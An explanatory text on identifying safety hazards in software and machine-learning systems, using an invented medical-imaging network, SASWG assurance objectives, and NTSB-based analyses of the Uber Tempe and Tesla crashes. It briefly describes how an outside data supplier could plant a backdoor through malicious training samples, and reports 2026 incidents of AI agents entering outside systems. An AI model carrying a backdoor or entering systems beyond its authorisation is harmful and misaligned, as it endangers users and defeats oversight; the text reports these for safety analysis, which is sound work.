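The pilots could not override these rules. They expected a crosswind, so they banked the aircraft to the right and came in slightly faster than usual. But the wind was behind them, and the aircraft was still banked when it touched the ground. Only one landing gear carried weight, and its wheel slid over the water without reaching 72 knots. Neither condition was met, so the spoilers and reversers stayed off when the pilots needed them.

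The software did what its detailed requirements specified, so testing it against them would not have revealed the problem. It even met the high-level requirement as Hawkins and colleagues word it, because nothing deployed in the air. The designers also meant the devices to work once the aircraft was on the ground, but the requirement did not say so. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases*, note that much of a requirement's meaning often goes unstated. They consider it impossible to write everything down at the start, because later design decisions raise details that could not have been known earlier.

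NASA's Mars Polar Lander illustrates the principle that software must meet its requirements. Its software probably shut down the descent engines too early, and the testers had not adequately checked how it would respond to a brief false signal from the touchdown sensors.

Hazardous behaviour can come from the design itself. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a Boeing 777 that left Perth for Kuala Lumpur on 1 August 2005. One of its accelerometers had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly ignored it and used a backup. Then the backup failed too. A restart had erased the record of the first fault, so the software started using the first accelerometer again. The crew received false readings and the autopilot behaved dangerously, but the pilot took over and returned safely to Perth. Simple mistakes can be just as serious. During the first Gulf War, a Patriot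 battery failed to intercept a missile, which killed 28 soldiers, partly because the battery's software lost precision when it converted numbers.

The 777 also illustrates the "+1". Its primary flight computer is the only source of control over the aircraft's pitch, roll and yaw, so the developers needed the highest level of assurance, including triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, a hard-wired system backs up the computerised one that protects the reactor. The two systems are unlikely to fail for the same reasons, so the engineers could accept less evidence for the software than if it had worked alone.

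Hawkins and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the principles, so the cases can't show what share of accidents the principles would have prevented. Some cases also fit more than one principle. For example, poor requirements contributed to the loss of the Mars lander, and an analyst could attribute the Warsaw accident to a missing requirement to brake on the ground.

### Turning a principle into a question

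To use a principle in a search, the analyst assumes that it is false for this system and asks how that could be.

| Principle | Question for the analyst |
|---|---|
| Requirements cover every software contribution to a hazard | Which harmful output does no requirement rule out? |
| Intent survives the breakdown into detail | When could every detailed requirement hold and the purpose still fail? |
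| The software meets its requirements | In which conditions has nobody checked? |
| Developers find hazardous behaviour | What could the software do that nobody asked for? |
| Confidence matches risk | Where does serious harm depend on weak evidence? |

The analyst should repeat these questions at each stage where people turn the system's purpose into something more detailed. Hawkins and colleagues use the same stages, or tiers, to structure a safety argument. At each tier, developers must show that the requirements still reflect the original intent and that the tier has added no hazardous behaviour. In the imaging example, the tiers could be the hospital's purpose, the written requirements, the labelled scans, the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) and the trained network. Five questions at five tiers give 25 prompts, which a small team could work through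 in an afternoon.

### The five questions applied to the imaging example

In this invented example, an analyst starts with a hazard the hospital already knows about, an All-Clear for a patient who has the disease.

The developers' only written requirement is that the network must return the correct diagnosis. When the analyst asks what "correct" means, the developers say it is what a panel of radiologists would conclude from the same image, the radiologist says it is what a later biopsy would show, and the hospital's manager says it is whatever leaves the patient healthiest. These definitions conflict when the disease is too small to appear on the scan. The panel would choose All-Clear, and so would a network that perfectly met the developers' definition, but the patient is still ill. No requirement on the network can solve this, so the hospital needs a requirement for its own procedures,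 such as a second scan after six months for high-risk patients.

Next, the analyst asks how the training data could fail to reflect the purpose. The hospital has no biopsy results for most of its old scans, so the developers label a scan "Treatment" if the patient received therapy. This label stands in for having the disease, much as weight on the landing gear stood in for being on the ground. Some sick patients refused therapy, so the developers label their scans "All-Clear", and the network learns to overlook disease that looks like theirs.

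The loss function can cause a similar problem. Suppose the network estimates the probability p that a patient has the disease and, to keep things simple, chooses only between Treatment and All-Clear. If a missed disease costs m and a needless treatment costs t, Treatment is the better choice when

p × m > (1 − p) × t, or equivalently p > t ÷ (m + t)

If the loss function counts a missed disease and a needless treatment equally, the network recommends Treatment only when the probability of disease is above 50%. If the doctors consider a missed disease nine times as bad as a needless treatment, the threshold should be 10%. With equal weighting, a network that works exactly as the developers trained it would give All-Clear to a patient with a 30% chance of disease, although her doctors would want to treat her.

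The analyst then asks what evidence shows that the network meets its requirements. Suppose the hospital will accept at most one miss per 1,000 sick patients. The network always gives the same answer to the same image, so the testers need thousands of different scans. If it misses none of 3,000 sick patients chosen at random from the population the hospital serves, the testers can be about 95% confident that it meets the limit. But if only 60 of those patients are children, the testers can't rule out with the same confidence that the network misses nearly one sick child in 20. The Mars lander example suggests another gap, because the testers may have used only complete images and never interrupted a transmission halfway.

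Analysts can identify hazards that learning introduces by asking what the network could do that nobody wanted. Suppose most of the sick patients in the training data came from a specialist ward whose scanner leaves a small mark in the corner of each image. The network may learn to detect the mark instead of the disease. It would do well in tests on the same hospital's scans but return All-Clear for sick patients scanned elsewhere.

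The third version of SASWG's guidance (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022) describes other ways unwanted behaviour can get in. An outsider who supplies data can add a few malicious samples that create a backdoor for an attacker to exploit later. Developers who adapt an existing network may inherit a backdoor from it. Software that prepares the data may also fill in missing values. In the imaging example, it might fill a missing part of a scan with average healthy tissue where the patient has a tumour.

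An analyst can look for unwanted behaviour in conventional software by reading its design. For example, someone who read that a restart erased the 777's record of faults could have asked what the software would do next. A neural network that relies on marks in the corners of images has no line of code that shows this, so the analyst has to guess the shortcut and test for it, for instance by covering the corners.

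Finally, the analyst asks how much confidence the risk requires. In the imaging example, nobody looks at a scan after an All-Clear, so the network is as critical to the patient as the flight computer is to the 777. The hospital could ask a radiologist to read every scan too, and then accept weaker evidence for the network, as at Sizewell B. Suppose the network misses 2% of sick patients and the radiologist misses 5%. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.1%. If the radiologist also overlooks half of the cases that the network misses, because the same faint tumours are hard for both to detect, together they miss 1%, ten times as many. A hospital that assumed independence without checking would have accepted too little evidence for the network.

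### SASWG's assurance objectives

SASWG's guidance, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, is a longer list of the same kind. Its objectives are statements that should be true of a safe autonomous system, and developers provide evidence for each one. The group worked out the objectives using three frameworks, each with several "projections", or viewpoints.

| Framework | Projections | Part of the imaging example |
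|---|---|---|
| Computation | Experience, task, algorithm, software, hardware | The network that classifies the image |
| Autonomy architecture | Tolerance, information provision, adaptation | Checks that each image is intact, or a second classifier |
| Platform | Behavioural specification, interacting items, people, environment | The whole service, including the scanner and patient records |

"Experience" means the data or environment the system learns from, and "task" means how well it has to perform. The projections overlap, and SASWG does not expect developers to organise their work around them.

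Alexander and colleagues' first version, from 2019, covered only computation, and they considered its objectives necessary but not sufficient for a safety argument. The 2020 version added the other two frameworks. It has 45 objectives, according to the Safety Critical Systems Club's undated draft leaflet, *SCSC Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG)*.

Objective COM1-3, under "experience", reads: "Data captures the required algorithm behaviour." The Safety Critical Systems Club explains that data suitable for teaching an algorithm to recognise road signs won't teach it to recognise emotions. Developers therefore have to argue that their data suits the behaviour they want. They can look for unusual samples and rare situations, and discuss what they find with domain experts. An analyst can use the same objective to find hazards by asking which behaviour the data leaves out. In the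 imaging example, the developers may have deleted every blurred scan to tidy up the collection, leaving the network with hardly any examples of when to return Re-Image.

Objective PLT1-2, at platform level, reads: "Acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined." An analyst can look for situations where nobody has defined this behaviour. For example, the hospital may never have decided what happens to waiting patients if the network is down for a week.

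SASWG revised the list in the third version after applying the guidance to several projects. It clarified the wording of one objective, PLT1-2, and dropped another, PLT1-3, as unnecessary. It also reworded ARC1-2, about inputs unlike those in training, because the group had wrongly assumed that training always uses a fixed collection of data, which is not true of reinforcement learning.

### Status, exclusions and cross-checks

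SASWG is open about having little evidence that the objectives work. Projects had applied them by 2022, but the Safety Critical Systems Club still considered their theoretical justification much stronger than their practical one. As in 2020, it did not judge them "proven through use". By contrast, the leaflet promoting the guidance calls it "world leading".

The group also deliberately leaves out several subjects. It focuses on machine learning and assumes that developers will follow existing standards for general safety engineering. It excludes staff competence and other organisational matters, which it expects a company's safety management system to cover. It says very little about legal requirements and omits the details of certification. SCSC's 2020 guidance also did not distinguish between more and less critical systems, so it had no counterpart to the "+1" principle. The 2022 version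 added advice on adjusting the objectives to criticality, illustrated with a two-level scheme.

SASWG checked its objectives for gaps by comparing them with other guidance. It matched the main section headings of UL 4600 with its own objectives or projections. For the body of knowledge from York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, it compared the structure of the safety argument, which covers defining the required behaviour, implementing it, controlling deviations from it and gaining approval for operation. These comparisons are useful for finding missing topics, but two documents can cover different problems under the same heading. The York comparison is also not fully independent, because Alexander works there.

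SASWG says each comparison was meant to show that the objectives matched the other document or that the guidance's purpose and scope justified any omission. A missing objective on staff training would pass this test because the group had already ruled the subject out of scope. The comparisons are therefore better evidence that SASWG covered its chosen scope than that it covered everything that could make a system unsafe.

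The abstract of the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) repeats the 2022 aims and exclusions almost word for word. The clearest change is that SASWG removed the comparisons, saying it had established confidence in the content. It published them separately and will not update them, though it still plans to review new standards informally. The published comparisons will therefore not cover later work such as ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies that specification to machine-learning components.

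### Checklists taken from standards

Engineers can turn almost any safety standard into a checklist by asking how the system could violate each clause. This takes little effort, works before the design is finished, and alerts people to problems they have never encountered. However, Hawkins and colleagues warn that engineers who concentrate on complying with the letter of a standard easily lose sight of its purpose.

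A checklist also inherits the gaps in its standard. Hawkins and colleagues compared their principles with the then-current versions of DO-178C (aircraft), IEC 61508 (electronic systems in general) and ISO 26262 (cars). All three standards dealt well with whether software meets its requirements. They were weaker on preserving intent, because they required developers to trace each detailed requirement back to a higher one but put too little emphasis on whether the two meant the same thing. They were weakest on analysing the software itself for new hazards, since they treated safety analysis as a task for the whole system. Learned behaviour introduces many of its hazards this way, so a team that used only these standards would have few prompts to look for them.

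### What the principles tend to miss

The principle about requirements depends on someone having already found the system's hazards. Hawkins and colleagues expect engineers to do this in an earlier safety assessment, typically with fault trees or HAZOP. Developers need requirements only for the hazards on the resulting list, so if the list is empty, they satisfy the principle without doing anything. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* addresses the same dependence in AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning. It recommends identifying credible hazards before starting, and warns that this is unlikely to go well if only engineers and safety staff take part. In the imaging example, the radiologist knew about the suspicious mass at the edge of the picture, and work on the requirements for detecting one disease would not have revealed it.

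Analysts who ask only about software also tend to overlook people, organisations and the environment. In the Warsaw accident, the principles direct attention to the rules for deploying the spoilers, but an investigator would also want to know why the crew expected a crosswind. Hawkins and colleagues do mention human factors, such as a warning that a pilot may not notice on a crowded display, but only as a complication in writing requirements. SASWG's platform framework helps by including projections for people and the environment, but it excludes organisational matters, which leaves a gap if a hospital has a poor safety management system or none at all. If managers cancel the weekly check of the network's answers because the department is short of staff, analysts are unlikely to identify the problem from either list. A control structure from STPA would at least include the managers.

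Analysts may also look for the faults of conventional software in learned behaviour. Someone who has just read about the 777 might ask what data the imaging network loses when it restarts. The network stores nothing from one image to the next, so this failure can't happen inside it, although it can happen in the conventional software that prepares the images. Breaking requirements down tier by tier also fits a neural network badly, because its developers go straight from a few written requirements to thousands of labelled scans. To avoid this bias, the analyst can note beside each question which parts of the system it applies to, and ask a machine-learning specialist to check.

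Another weakness is that the wording could fit any system. SASWG admits that it sometimes uses terms like "appropriate" and "suitable" so that the guidance will apply widely, and it expects users to justify how they interpret them. Objective COM1-1, for example, is "Data is acquired and controlled appropriately", and a busy team can answer yes and move on. A simple check is for the team to replace the system's name in its answer with another system's. If "we store the data securely and record every change" is equally true of a parcel sorter, the team has not yet found a hazard of the imaging system. The team should have to name an output, the person it could hurt and the circumstances.

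### Whether the principles should find hazards at all

Defenders can reply that critics expect the principles to do what other methods are for. Hawkins and colleagues present the principles as the basis of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. They say the argument must justify the claim that the developers have identified every way the software could contribute to a hazard. They expect the developers to find these ways with other techniques, typically fault trees and an analysis of how each function could fail. SASWG likewise used its frameworks to identify objectives and never claimed that the frameworks would produce a list of hazards.

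This reply is largely right, because a reviewer who uses the principles to test an argument can find an unsupported claim without knowing every hazard. But the principle about hazardous software behaviour does require developers to discover such behaviour. Hawkins and colleagues recommend systematically considering how the software could fail and what the effects would be, which gives a team less guidance than HAZOP's guide words do.

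The reversed questions can still add hazards to a list from another method. The hospital's workshop listed 23 hazards without mentioning an attacker, but asking what the network could do that nobody wanted leads to the backdoor. The same question is unlikely to lead to the hazard of a recall letter going to a patient's old address, because that can happen even when all the software works as intended.

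## Learning from accidents and incidents

Accident analysis starts from real harm rather than imagined harm, so it can reveal hazards that experts had stopped noticing and that designers never wrote down. It also shows how several weaknesses combined to cause an accident, which is hard to predict from a design. Incidents, where something went wrong but nobody got hurt, can reveal the same hazards. But analysts can study only events that somebody noticed and reported, and they usually know the outcome before they start.

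### How to analyse a set of cases

The analyst writes down a rule for choosing cases before studying any of them closely. A second person should be able to apply the rule and get the same list, as they could with "every crash since 2016 in which a federal agency investigated a car's automation." Choosing "the most instructive accidents" doesn't work, because nobody can tell how instructive a case is until they have studied it. Readers need the rule to judge whether a set of accidents, such as SASWG's from 2018, is representative.

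Next, the analyst should build a timeline of what happened, with a source for each entry. It should begin well before the harm, because a staffing decision made months earlier may matter as much as anything in the final minute. Where the sources don't establish what happened, the analyst should leave a gap.

The analyst then separates findings from inferences. A speed from a data recorder is a finding, while "a more attentive driver would have stopped in time" is an inference about something that did not happen. That inference may well be sound, but it depends on assumptions about visibility and reaction times. If someone later corrects a finding, the analyst needs to know which inferences relied on it.

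The analyst then restates each cause at the level at which it could recur. Suppose a hospital sends Anna Jones the scan result of another patient called Jones. That exact event will probably never happen again, and "poor communication" is too broad a cause to act on. "The software matches results to patients by surname" describes a fault that could hurt patients at any hospital with the same software and that an engineer could fix.

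Finally, the analyst checks each suspected cause against systems that had no accident. Suppose eight out of ten hospitals that mixed up results were short of staff at night, but so were 80 out of 100 hospitals that had no mix-ups. The shortage may still have contributed, but these figures don't show that it made a mix-up more likely. This step can take a lot of effort, because few people write reports about hospitals where nothing went wrong.

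### The Tempe collision

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel to monitor it and take over in an emergency.

The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents and does not assign blame. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, adds details about the software from the agency's supporting documents. Together they give this sequence:

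| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The safety driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.5 | The software classifies her as "other" and treats her as a stationary object in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | The software classifies her as a bicycle and recognises an emergency, but waits one second in case it is a false alarm |
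| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | The wait ends and an alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed its classification, it lost access to Herzberg's earlier movements, so it could not use them to predict that she would keep walking across the road. It could assume a likely goal for some kinds of object, but not for a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. The designers had added the one-second wait to reduce hard braking for false alarms. At 40 mph, a car travels nearly 60 feet in that time. When the wait ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision. The designers had not let it brake hard just to soften an impact and relied on the driver to do that instead. According to Macrae, police investigators calculated that Herzberg would have crossed safely if she'd had time to walk another 2.1 feet.

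The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automation. Her phone records indicated that she was streaming a television show. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. But they called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people who supervise a machine come to trust it too much and stop watching it closely.

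Uber had made this more likely and more dangerous. In October 2017, it cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. When active, Uber's system also turned off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

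Regulators had done little to check any of this. Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests of automated vehicles, and the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) let companies decide whether to submit an assessment of their own safety. Macrae says Uber chose Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California had revoked the company's licences.

The road's design also contributed to the crash. A brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath, although there were four signs against crossing there. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on.

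The NTSB's wording about Herzberg shows how to separate findings from inferences. Blood tests showed drugs that can impair judgement, which is a finding. The investigators inferred only that her decision to cross there was "possibly" due to drug use, and they recorded that they could not determine how she had reached the central reservation.

### What a purely technical reading would miss

An engineer who read only about the software would find several real hazards, all of them fixable. The car lost an object's history when it reclassified the object, delayed its response to an emergency, and did not brake hard when a collision was certain. Fortune reported Uber's claim that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact, so the engineer might reasonably conclude that Uber had solved the problem.

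But Uber could still have put its next software fault on the road in the same way. One person had to watch a repetitive process on shifts of about eight hours, and nobody regularly checked whether she was still watching. Uber had no dedicated safety manager to question the removal of the second driver. According to Macrae, engineers could test new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests. An analysis of the car alone would leave out all of these hazards.

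Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023), in *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, argue that this omission is common. They say hazard analyses concentrate on technical failures and typically leave out many of the people whose decisions could cause them. They compared the NTSB's findings with what a bow-tie analysis would have covered. This analysis uses a diagram with a hazardous event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and protective measures in between. They concluded that a bow-tie analysis would not have been sufficient, because it did not specify several of the roles and causes involved. They made this comparison in hindsight, so it shows more clearly what the diagram lacked than what a different method would have found before the crash.

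Their hypothetical example of a road-sign database shows why roles matter. The people who collect more than 100,000 images don't expect anyone to use them for safety, and they label some incorrectly. Engineers then train a car's software on the images, and the car fails to recognise a stop sign. A technical analysis might end with the finding that the network misclassifies signs. Asking who chose the data, and whether they knew what it was for, reveals a hazard that could affect every product trained on the same collection.

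An organisational reading can also leave things out. Appicharla (2025) complains in *From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management* that the NTSB did not investigate the machine-learning algorithms or establish whether gaps in the training data caused the wrong classifications. The agency's six recommendations went to two government bodies, an association of vehicle administrators and Uber, and none concerned how software classifies objects. If Uber's training data contained too few people pushing bicycles, other developers may have had the same gap in theirs, and the recommendations would not have led them to look for it.

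### How the accident model steers the result

Investigators start with a general idea of how accidents happen, called an accident model, which affects what they look for. In a chain-of-events model, an accident is the last event in a sequence, and stopping any earlier event would have prevented it. In a systems model, accidents come from interactions between equipment, people, companies and governments, so investigators also look for causes far from the scene.

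Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to the Tempe collision in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*. One, STEP (Sequential Timed Event Plotting), places each person's or machine's actions on a timeline. Another, AcciMap, arranges decisions and events by level, from equipment at the bottom to government and international influences at the top, and draws links between them.

| Subject | Chain of events (STEP) | Systems model (AcciMap) |
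|---|---|---|
| Start of the story | The driver takes the car out at 9.14 pm | No national or international standards exist for testing automated cars |
| The driver | She looks at her phone and sees Herzberg too late | She also has to watch the system and make notes, alone, on an eight-hour shift |
| Scope of the analysis | The people and machines directly involved that evening | 19 people, organisations and other actors, with 39 decisions, actions and events |

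Stanton and colleagues list 21 possible recommendations, including putting phones in the glovebox, fencing off the central reservation, using two drivers and requiring permits for road tests. Someone who saw just the timeline would probably recommend only banning phones from the car.

The two kinds of model overlap in practice. Stanton and colleagues also drew a fault tree, a method from the older, event-based tradition, and traced the driver's phone use to long shifts, repetitive work and being alone. A careful analyst can therefore use a simple method to find causes it doesn't prompt for, although a hurried one is likely to miss them.

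Broader models such as AcciMap also have problems. A map with 39 entries does little to show which ones mattered most, and two analysts might draw quite different maps. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on the reliability or validity of most of the methods. They recommend AcciMap, but they scored some of the criteria using their own expertise and took others from the theory of accidents that AcciMap is based on.

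The result also depends on which facts are available. Stanton and colleagues analysed the crash before the final NTSB report, using a short preliminary report and news coverage. They described the road as unlit and recommended better lights, but the NTSB found that street lights lit the road and that five of the six near the crash were working when police arrived. Stanton and colleagues also applied Leveson's systems theory, the basis of STPA, and found that the failures had more to do with control than with feedback. The NTSB later reported that managers rarely reviewed the drivers' behaviour, which is a serious failure of feedback.

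Appicharla's own analysis is a clear example of an analyst finding the kind of cause his model includes. In his model, mental shortcuts and biases are a cause of accidents, and four of his first five lessons from Tempe name a bias among designers, engineers, other experts or accident analysts. Some of these diagnoses may be correct, but he inferred them largely from people's decisions, which haste or a shortage of money could also explain.

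### Williston and Delray Beach

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) concerns a crash on 7 May 2016, when a Tesla Model S hit a semitrailer near Williston, Florida, while its Autopilot system was controlling speed and steering. The Tesla's driver died. According to EHS Today (2017), he had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, and neither he nor the car applied the brakes.

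The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had let him stop paying attention for long periods and use the system against the manufacturer's guidance.

Comparing this case with Tempe helps show which lessons are general. The Tesla driver was a customer in his own car, with no employer to review his behaviour or assign a second driver, so recommendations about staffing would not have helped. However, both systems depended on a person's attention and did too little to maintain it, and this cause is specific enough for a designer to address.

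In 2019, another Tesla drove under a semitrailer at Delray Beach, Florida, and again the driver died. The NTSB found almost the same causes as in the Williston crash, and added that Tesla had failed to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for. The agency had correctly identified the hazard and published its conclusions about Williston in 2017, but this did not prevent a similar crash.

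### Macrae's five sources of risk

Macrae wanted a general account of how autonomous systems fail, including how people and organisations contribute. He collected 48 documents about the Tempe collision: 18 from the NTSB, seven from Uber and 23 press reports. He labelled every relevant statement, compared the labels, and repeatedly merged them into broader categories. This gave him 24 patterns in five groups.

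| Source of risk | What it covers | Example from Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Parts that depend on each other, so that a fault spreads | Wrong classifications prevented the software from predicting a path, which ruled out early braking |
| Organisational | Supervision, expertise and management | Uber had no routine way to monitor its drivers' attention |
| Technological | The abilities and limits of the equipment | The software waited a second before responding to an emergency |
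| Epistemic | Gaps in what people know about the system | Managers reportedly took several days to review serious near misses |
| Cultural | Shared beliefs and priorities | Managers reportedly concentrated on the number of miles driven |

The connections between the groups are probably more useful than the groups themselves. Press reports described new targets at Uber in November 2017 that allowed no more than one "bad experience" per ride for passengers. A few days later, Uber reportedly removed the software's emergency braking to reduce sudden manoeuvres. An analyst looking only at the technology would find that a safety function was missing. An analyst using Macrae's approach would also identify the target behind its removal, which could lead Uber to remove other safety functions later.

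Macrae's epistemic examples matter most for hazard identification. Safety drivers regularly met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks and were trained for this, but the software had no goal to assign to such pedestrians. One department had therefore identified a hazard that another had failed to deal with. The testing also produced surprises faster than people could study them. One test car had driven on the pavement, and a few days before the fatal crash a manager recommended driving the cars no more than necessary. Macrae concludes that companies should limit the scale of their testing to what they can learn from.

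He calls the framework provisional and notes that some of the press reporting is contested. According to one report, the software disengaged once every one to three miles in the three weeks before the crash. If that is right, the driver had frequent reminders that the system could fail, which fits poorly with the idea that she had come to trust it too much. Drivers may have learned where on the familiar loop the software tended to disengage and relaxed elsewhere, but this is a guess.

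A more basic problem is that all 24 patterns come from one company, Uber, which had a fatal accident. Macrae did not systematically check whether companies without one had the same patterns, but his sources allow a rough check of some of them. The emphasis on miles driven was common in the industry at the time, so it does little to explain why Uber had the accident and others didn't. Uber's use of a single driver in each car is a more likely explanation, because Fortune reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two. Macrae also cites a report that Uber's staff could not halt testing over a safety concern, although other developers considered it standard practice to let staff do so. These are only a few comparisons, and Uber's cars may also have differed from the others in how far, where and when they drove.

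### Events that never reach the analyst

A kind of event enters the record only if it happens and somebody detects and discloses it. Statistical methods can roughly estimate how many kinds have not yet appeared in the record, but they can't correct for events that people systematically overlook or keep secret.

A street can have hazards that its accident record doesn't show, as the one in Tempe did. The NTSB found no pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years of crash records for that stretch of road, so an analyst who searched past accidents for hazards in early 2018 would have found nothing wrong with it. But the misleading brick path was already there, and a count three months after the crash recorded 66 pedestrians in a day, although a nearby concert had probably raised the number.

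Severe and public cases also dominate because they leave more material to study. Macrae chose the Tempe crash partly because no other failure of an autonomous system had produced so much public material. Reporters investigated Uber's earlier near misses largely because Herzberg died. If she had been 2.1 feet further across the road, the software, the staffing and the missing safety plan would have been the same, but there would probably have been no federal investigation and none of the 48 documents to study.

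Even when companies disclose events, outsiders may not learn of them for months. In 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by operating other software, entered outside systems several times. Anthropic disclosed in July that such events had occurred since April. Google confirmed a May event in September. The US government learned in September of a June event involving a Medicare portal. An analyst who compiled these cases in August would have found Anthropic's but could easily have missed the other two. The most recent months in any such list will therefore tend to look safer than they were.

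Mandatory reporting helps, but it captures only the events the rule defines. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require safety self-assessments from everyone testing automated vehicles on public roads. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. A rule about crashes does not cover a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without touching it, or a test car that drives along an empty sidewalk and returns to the road. Comparing two companies' crash records also requires knowing how many miles each company drove.

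### Hindsight and lessons that travel too far

Knowing the outcome makes its causes look obvious, an effect that Fischhoff described in 1975. After the Tempe collision, the removal of the second driver looks like a clear warning. But by the day before, Uber's cars had driven that loop about 50,000 times, and a manager could have cited this as evidence that the testing was safe.

The best protection against hindsight bias is to give more weight to documents written before the accident. The manager's recommendation to drive less and the training about pedestrians outside crosswalks both came before the crash, so neither depends on hindsight. The analyst should also look for earlier warnings that were not followed by an accident. If managers had received a similar recommendation every month for two years, this one would have been much harder to recognise as important. It also helps to stop the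 timeline at several points and ask what the people involved knew then, and what else they might reasonably have expected to happen.

Analysts also tend to draw lessons for all technologies from a few cases involving one. Appicharla applies lessons from the Tempe crash to autonomous trains. Some plausibly transfer, such as the need to examine the decisions of managers and regulators. Others are specific to roads. Trains stop slowly and cannot steer around a pedestrian, so extra seconds of warning may help them much less than they would help a car. He also hypothesizes that people underestimate the risk of autonomous trains colliding and overestimate how often human supervisors will fail, but one car crash cannot establish how often either happens on a railway.

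### What transfers to the imaging example

The imaging example has no driver, no road and no emergency that develops in seconds. Like findings borrowed from other domains, each lesson from Tempe applies to the hospital only if the condition it depends on holds there. The hospital details below are invented.

| Finding from Tempe | Condition it depends on | Does it apply to the imaging example? |
|---|---|---|
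| Reclassifying an object erased its history | The system follows something over time | Not to the network, which treats each image separately, but possibly to record software that replaces an old result with a new one |
| The software delayed its response to avoid false alarms | Designers suppress warnings that annoy people | Yes, if the developers make Re-Image rarer because patients complain about repeat scans |
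| One person watched alone for hours | A person supervises the system | Not in the original design, but yes if the hospital adds a radiologist to check every result |
| Nobody reviewed near misses quickly | The system produces events worth reviewing | Yes, if patients return with symptoms after an All-Clear and nobody tells the developers |
| A comfort target weakened a safety function | Managers set targets that compete with safety | Yes, if the hospital rewards staff for the number of scans they complete each day |

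The findings about organisations transfer more easily than those about the car's software, but they are vaguer. A finding such as "managers set competing targets" is true of most hospitals, so the analyst still has to identify a specific target and work out which patient it could hurt.

A medical case that Macrae mentions briefly is a closer match for the imaging network than any car crash. Developers built a model to help decide which pneumonia patients a hospital should admit. It rated patients who also had asthma as lower risk, although their real risk was higher. The pattern it learned was real because the hospital always sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better than other pneumonia patients. The imaging network could make the same mistake. Suppose doctors have always immediately treated patients with a certain bright spot on their scans, and nearly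 all recovered. If the developers label old scans by whether the patient later became seriously ill, the network will learn that the spot is harmless and return All-Clear.

The hospital's own incidents would be even more relevant, but wrong All-Clears are easier to detect than needless treatments, as in its old patient records. Suppose the system makes 40 of each error in a year, and staff identify 30 of the wrong All-Clears but only four of the needless treatments. The hospital would conclude from these records that wrong All-Clears were more than seven times as common as needless treatments.

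## Using language models to propose hazards

All the methods described so far take a lot of people's time. A HAZOP of a modest design can take 160 hours, and engineers should repeat parts of it whenever the design changes. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer written prompts, can fill in a similar worksheet in minutes. Its entries usually read well, but the team still has to check which are true of its system and which hazards are missing.

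### From a description to a reviewed list

The analyst first writes a description of the system, covering its parts, its commands, the people around it and anything the designers have not yet decided. If the description leaves out a part, the analysis will probably miss the hazards involving that part. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of different lengths with a tool that uses language models for STPA. A 66-word description of the tool itself left out the component that compares answers from several models, and the resulting analysis did not include the hazard of comparing them badly.

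The analyst then prompts for one step of an established method at a time. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS says in *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* that a single request to list the hazards tends to produce answers that are inconsistently structured and hard to trace to the description. In its proposed workflow, the model first drafts a fuller description and a set of requirements. An engineer reviews both before the model proposes any hazards, so that a mistake in the description does not carry over into later steps.

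Ordinary software can also stop a model from skipping questions. In the tool by Tetteh and colleagues, the model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. The software then creates four blank entries for every control action, one for each of STPA's types of unsafe control action, and the model has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. As in any STPA, the analysis does not cover a controller that is missing from the control structure.

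People then accept, correct or reject each entry and write down why. It helps if each entry must cite the sentence in the description that it relies on. The team should also log the exact model version, prompts, settings, date and unedited answers. If a patient is later hurt, the team can use the log to check whether the model never proposed the hazard or a reviewer rejected it. Repeating the run would not settle this, because a provider can change its model without notice and the same settings can produce different answers.

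### Drafting, reviewing and comparing

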